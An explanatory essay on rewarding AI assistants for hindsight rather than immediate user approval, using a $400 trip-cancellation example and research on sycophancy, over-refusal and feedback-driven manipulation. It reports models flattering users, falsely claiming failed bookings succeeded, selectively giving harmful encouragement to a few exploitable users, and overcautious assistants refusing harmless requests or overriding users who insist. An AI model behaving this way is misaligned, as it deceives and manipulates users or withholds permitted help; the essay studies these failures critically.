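Suppose raters compare two replies to "ugh, just cancel the whole trip". In one, the assistant says "Done! Everything's cancelled". In the other, it mentions the $400 cancellation fee and asks whether to go ahead. If 73% of raters prefer the first reply, it will score one point higher than the second, and training will make the assistant more likely to answer that way. Nobody asked the raters again the next morning, when some of them might have chosen differently.

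*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, objects that single-session ratings put too much weight on making people feel better immediately and keeping the conversation smooth. Such ratings reward an assistant for satisfying a momentary preference, because the rater has not had time to form any other.

Training on users' thumbs-up clicks can also discourage clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in use, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and saved it for the final answer. Models that predicted thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank possible answers.

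People don't necessarily dislike being asked, though. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who got clarifying questions were more satisfied with the eventual response. Rating the whole conversation instead of each reply might therefore be a fairer way to judge questions. But the people who were asked also spent less time checking the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the response broke one of their requirements, they were more likely to leave the fault in if the model had asked about that requirement. An assistant that asks about the fee may gain trust it hasn't earned on the rest of the task.

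### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI found out how misleading quick approval can be. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had been flattering people, fuelling their anger and "urging impulsive actions". It might have encouraged someone who had just quarrelled with a friend to cancel the trip, when they needed to hear about the cancellation fee.

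OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks may not have been the only cause of the increased flattery.

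The checks before release had a similar weakness. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and trusted the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

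In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. But discarding the ratings would also discard useful complaints, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Collecting ratings later might keep the complaints while reducing the reward for flattery.

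### Rating the advice after the purchase

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it would be wrong to let people make expensive mistakes just to collect their ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. Their method, hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant about a decision.
2. The user acts, for example by buying one of three televisions or none.
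3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the user needed.
4. The user, or another model standing in for them, rates the assistant's help in light of the outcome.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of help that got better ratings.

The rating in step 4 is a hindsight rating, given once the consequences of the assistant's help are known. A rating given on the spot depends on what the user expects to happen, and an assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the television, so a false claim no longer helps its rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the assistant can't gain by distorting it.

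They tested the method in an online marketplace, in restaurant recommendations and in advice about courses. Each choice had three options, and the assistant could see their prices and features while the user had to ask. A larger language model played the users and judged the assistant's help, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. Liang and colleagues measured how well each user did with a figure they called utility:

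| What the user does | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses nothing | 0 |
| Chooses something that doesn't meet their requirement | −1 |
| Chooses something that does | Lowest price of a suitable option ÷ price paid |

Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television costs $800 therefore gets 0.8.

In the marketplace, training on immediate ratings made simulated users steadily more satisfied while their utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and utility. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three televisions were 8K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none were.

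Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the help. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the help again, and buyers could return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
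| Rating on the spot, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the ratings on the spot would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

### From televisions to trips

The researchers had told the shoppers what to want, so the simulation only had to reveal whether a product had a certain feature. To simulate the morning after a cancelled trip, a model would have to predict whether the user would still be angry, whether the two travellers would make up, and how much the user would mind losing $400. If the simulated users nearly always regretted what they did after a quarrel, the assistant would learn to distrust angry people in general. Simulated regret is a form of hypothetical reflection, so it too could be based on the designer's idea of a sensible person.

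Simulation does have one advantage over real hindsight, since it can reduce the influence of luck. A developer can simulate 100 mornings and average the ratings, so a 5% chance of a storm closing the airport has only a small effect on the result.

The usual rating scale creates another problem because the lowest rating is one star whether a mistake cost $400 or $40,000. Suppose users give five stars if they still want the cancellation in the morning and one star if they don't. If 95% still want it, an assistant that cancels immediately averages 4.8 stars. An assistant that asks first could score lower because its question is slightly annoying, even though the benefit of asking far outweighs the annoyance. Developers would need to give more weight to ratings of expensive decisions, or record the losses separately.

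Researchers could test the simulations against real users' later opinions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that collects these opinions. If someone asks a chatbot about a holiday, BITE prompts them to rate the conversation for qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. When a booking confirmation later arrives in their email, BITE asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. It also requests permission before sharing their browsing history from the time in between.

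In a two-week trial with eight people, BITE recorded 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. When people changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them. They attributed the changes to checking other sources and revisiting their options, not just to the passage of time. Eight people are too few to show how common such changes are, and a booking email doesn't prove that anyone followed the chatbot's advice. But the trial suggests a practical way to ask people about an assistant's help after they have had a chance to act on it.

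Developers could also learn from what users do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after a reply, and can reward some and penalise others. One useful signal might be whether the user tries to undo something the assistant did within a day.

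### Talking it through in advance

Another approach is to help people work out what they want before training the assistant to provide it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people what counted as respectful behaviour for a character gathering apples in a simple computer world where other characters owned some of the orchards.

Each person looked at a few varied examples and explained why the character's behaviour was or wasn't respectful. A language model guessed which features mattered to them, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might consider. The person could then revise their definition. Next, the system asked about an example it found especially hard to judge. A language model then judged new examples on that person's behalf, using the whole conversation as its instructions.

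This personal judge scored 68% at predicting the person's verdicts, where guessing would score 50%. A similar judge built without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people considered moral dilemmas for a driverless car, and the judges scored 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. But ordinary software trained on 30 of each person's verdicts scored 79% on the car dilemmas. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when people disagree with one another and examples are scarce.

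The conversations took about 16 minutes in the apple study and 18 in the car study. That is far too long for a decision about one trip, but a user might spend that long deciding when an assistant should check with them in future. They could go through imaginary requests and explain why they would want to be asked about a fare but not a restaurant table.

Concrete cases like these are probably more useful than general principles. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how much weight people gave to an answer's length when they rated it. Their stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of that weight, but their requests for shorter answers in other conversations did. An assistant may therefore learn less from "I want to be thoughtful about money" than from "you should have told me about that fee".

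The conversation can also change the views it is meant to uncover. Several people in the apple study revised their idea of respect after the language model suggested something they hadn't considered. They may have discovered what they really thought or adopted a plausible suggestion. Developers could make the second less likely by having users describe their own cases before the model suggests any.

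### Four versions of one request

The paired messages that would test how an assistant handles haste could also help to train it. The following set is only an illustration, and shows the response that earns a reward in each case:

| | Low stakes: a restaurant table, free to rebook | High stakes: a trip with a $400 cancellation fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hasty | "ugh, just cancel dinner": cancel it | "ugh, just cancel the whole trip": state the fee and ask once |
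| Deliberate | "Please cancel Friday's table, we've decided to eat at home": cancel it | "Please cancel the trip, we've talked it over and accept the $400 fee": cancel it |

Each example then continues. If the assistant has stated the fee and the user replies "yes, cancel it", only cancelling earns a reward, however angry the reply sounds. A possible set of scores is:

| Situation | Acts | Asks | Refuses |
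| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes, either wording | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| High stakes, hasty wording | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| High stakes, deliberate wording | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| The user insists after hearing the fee | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Refusing scores worst in every row because it takes the decision away from the user. This assumes the set contains only lawful requests about the user's own affairs. If a developer wants an exception, such as an hour's delay before someone transfers their life savings, it would be better to write it as a fixed rule that users can read. A model rewarded for sometimes ignoring a clear yes might start ignoring clear answers in other cases.

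The set also needs examples in which the tone is misleading. Otherwise, the model might learn to react to "ugh" instead of the missing information. If a user says "I don't care about the $400, cancel the damn trip," the model should cancel it. It should ask first when the request is "Could you please cancel the Lisbon trip?" because a polite user may not know about the fee either. With these examples, the model has to look for signs that the user knows the cost, and tone matters only when the stakes are moderate and there is little other evidence.

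Training must also penalise needless questions. If a developer penalises only regretted actions, the model's best strategy is to ask before doing anything, even adjusting the heating. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, found that asking more questions didn't consistently improve results, and that users could answer a smaller share of the questions as the number grew. The researchers therefore trained models to ask for information that was both important and within the user's power to supply. "Do you accept the $400 fee?" meets both conditions, but "Will you regret this?" may fail the second, since an angry person can't easily know the answer.

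### Keeping score

A single overall score can make an overcautious assistant look excellent. Three imaginary assistants show why a developer needs several measures. In this example, users would later want to take back some of their requests but would stand by most of them:

| Measure | Cautious | Obliging | Selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regretted actions caught | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| Needless questions | 60% | 0% | 3% |
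| Compliance after override | 80% | No cases | 100% |

The top row covers requests the user would later want to take back, and shows the share that the user withdrew after the assistant questioned them. "Needless questions" is the share of requests the assistant questioned even though the user would stand by them and already knew the downsides. "Compliance after override" is how often the assistant complied after the user heard its concern and insisted. The cautious assistant catches the most mistakes, but it often interrupts people and ignores one in five of those who insist.

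Developers should also report missed regrets and needless questions separately for groups an assistant is more likely to misread, such as disabled users and people writing in their second language. If a tenth of users write in a second language and get needless questions 12% of the time, while everyone else gets them 2% of the time, the overall rate is only 3%.

Reporting errors by group doesn't mean assistants should sort people into groups. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that labelling people as vulnerable restricts some who need no protection and misses others who do. They propose that an AI system respond to the situation and drop its assessment when the situation ends. By that standard, an assistant that asks a user one extra question after a quarrel shouldn't still treat them as impulsive the following week.

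Existing tests cover parts of this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, including on instructions with serious, irreversible consequences. It accepts either asking for confirmation or refusing outright to take the risky step. That may be reasonable when the main worry is reckless action, but a test of respect for users has to score the two responses differently.

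*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly for needless questions. In its benchmark, a model should act if one action suits every possibility consistent with what it knows about the person. It should ask if different possibilities call for different actions, and propose changing a requirement if nothing can satisfy the request. The models could recognise cases that called for a question or a change, but they also asked or proposed changes when they already had good grounds to act. For example, an assistant doesn't need to know whether a user is cancelling the restaurant because of the quarrel or a cold if the user would want it cancelled either way.

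### When caution spreads

Models often apply a lesson more widely than their developers meant. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, a test with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Some models trained to be safe refused many of these questions, seemingly because they had learned to avoid alarming words instead of alarming requests.

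An assistant trained to question rash cancellations could become wary of all cancellations, or of anyone who swears. It might add a warning when asked to write a strongly worded complaint, or refuse to help someone leave a job they have hated for years. Developers can check for this by testing the assistant on requests unlike those in training, such as an angry but carefully reasoned resignation. They can also compare refusal rates before and after training, including on tasks unrelated to money or quarrels.

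### Teaching users to approve

Even an assistant that rarely refuses could learn to change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Besides the familiar problem of self-binding, they point out that an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries because that works better than encouraging healthy habits. She would end up content with her diet and pleased with the assistant, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

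Carroll and colleagues model people whose standards change and may change because of what an AI system does. They compare eight possible training objectives, four of which show the main difficulty:

| Whose judgement training rewards | Reason for choosing it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's at each moment | They are the one living through it | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
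| The user's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections no longer count |
| The user's at the start | There seems to be no reason to change their mind | It can hold them to views they have outgrown |
| Every version of the user's at once | No version ends up worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable choice |

In one example, a recommendation system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates this, so the first step scores −100. Once his views have changed, he likes what the system is doing, so each further step scores 100. If the system adds up his reactions as they happen, the total for influencing him becomes positive at the third step. If only his final opinion counts, the system does better by influencing him even when there is just one step.

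A hindsight rating resembles the judgement at the end. An assistant trained on ratings given the next morning might learn to cancel the trip and then send the user reassuring messages about how brave they had been, which would get it a good rating without improving the decision. Hindsight simulation makes it harder for an assistant to get good ratings by making false claims about products, but the rater has still talked with the assistant, and that conversation may have changed what they value.

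The most cautious objective in the table has a different problem. It is designed to protect people from influence, but it could make the assistant refuse a user's instruction. If the angry user wants to cancel the trip and the calm one would want to keep it, cancelling leaves the calm one worse off than doing nothing, so the assistant would have to leave the trip booked even after a clear yes.

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either encouraged unwanted influence or were too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. Kanwal and Tran would likewise judge an AI system by how it influences people. They want any change in people's values to be one those people endorse on reflection, with limits that guard against manipulation.

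Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give experimental evidence for these worries in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim success, because admitting the error tended to bring bad feedback.

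The researchers then used another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk people out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A confirmation step can therefore hide an assistant's failure while sounding considerate. To detect this, developers could check whether an assistant asks more questions when its tools have failed.

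In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly, so average results would hardly reveal the problem. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Real people may respond differently from simulated ones, but an assistant's stated concern for a user is weak evidence that it is acting in their interests.

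### Protections that don't depend on good training

Because training can fail in these ways, users also need protections that other people can check:

| Safeguard | With the trip | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible reasons | "Cancelling costs $400" | Remove the fee and see whether the question disappears |
| One-step override | "Yes" cancels the trip | Count the steps needed to go ahead and to stop |
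| User-set rules | "Only check with me above $100" | Try $90 and $110 fees, in calm and angry wording |
| No silent delays | "I haven't cancelled anything yet" | Compare what it tells the user with a log of its actions |

If an assistant gives a cancellation fee as its reason for asking before it cancels something, trainers can test whether that is the real reason by removing the fee. If the assistant still asks when cancelling is free, something else is prompting the question, perhaps the user's tone. Users can also check a fact such as a fee more easily than a claim about their state of mind.

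Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of openness. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, by Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between AI systems with different ethical features. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, but the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Many users may therefore never open a settings page, so the default needs to work well for them.

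Users should decide when an assistant checks with them, and they can do so by setting rules. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that an AI system meant to help people flourish can become paternalistic if it has hidden values and presents its nudges as kindness. A spending limit the user chose has no hidden values. It should take precedence over whatever the assistant has learned about the user, so "don't check with me below $100" still applies to a furious message about a $90 ticket.

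An assistant can delay a task silently even if it mentions the delay later. If a user asks at one o'clock to cancel a trip and learns at nine that it is still booked, they have lost eight hours in which they could have cancelled it themselves. If the assistant says immediately that it is waiting, the user can overrule it or do the task another way.

### "You are free to refuse"

Questions can also make people more determined to do what they were about to do. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened experience reactance, an unpleasant state that makes them want to restore that freedom. After the Miami area banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there rated those detergents as more effective than shoppers did in Tampa, where they were still on sale.

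Advice can have a similar effect. In experiments published in 2004, Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found that when unsolicited recommendations contradicted people's first impressions, some people deliberately went against the recommendations. A user who replies "yes, cancel it, obviously" may be partly reacting to the question. The assistant should still obey, but a developer shouldn't treat that reply as proof that the user had thought the request over.

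Reminding people that the choice is theirs can reduce resistance. In a French experiment published in 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had someone ask strangers for money for the bus. About 10% agreed to a plain request, compared with 47.5% when the person added that the stranger was free to accept or refuse. This is encouraging for an assistant that ends its question with "It's up to you", but it also shows that the phrase can be strongly persuasive. "It's up to you, but most people would sleep on it" mentions the user's freedom while pushing for one answer. A developer could test different wordings and keep the one that leaves people best informed about the fee, even if another wording leads more of them to keep the trip.

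### Who gains from an impulse

Not all companies want users to reconsider. *Position* points out that usage-based pricing and user-retention targets reward quick, easy interactions, while companies rarely measure longer-term results. Liang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, shopping chatbots like Amazon's Rufus learn from ratings of the conversation rather than from whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

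A seller can also make a choice harder only when that benefits the seller. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. An assistant trained to increase a seller's revenue could similarly learn to buy things without checking and ask "are you sure?" only when someone wants to cancel.

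Training on hindsight could change this if the seller loses money when customers regret a purchase. A shop that pays for the return of a television, for example, has some reason to train its chatbot on what happens after the sale. When tickets are non-refundable, the customer bears the loss, and the seller may prefer a quick sale. Even where returns are free, a shop could use the same data to find customers who regret their purchases but never return them. Training on hindsight helps users only if the developer uses it to prevent purchases that customers would regret, so outside testers would need to check regret as well as returns.
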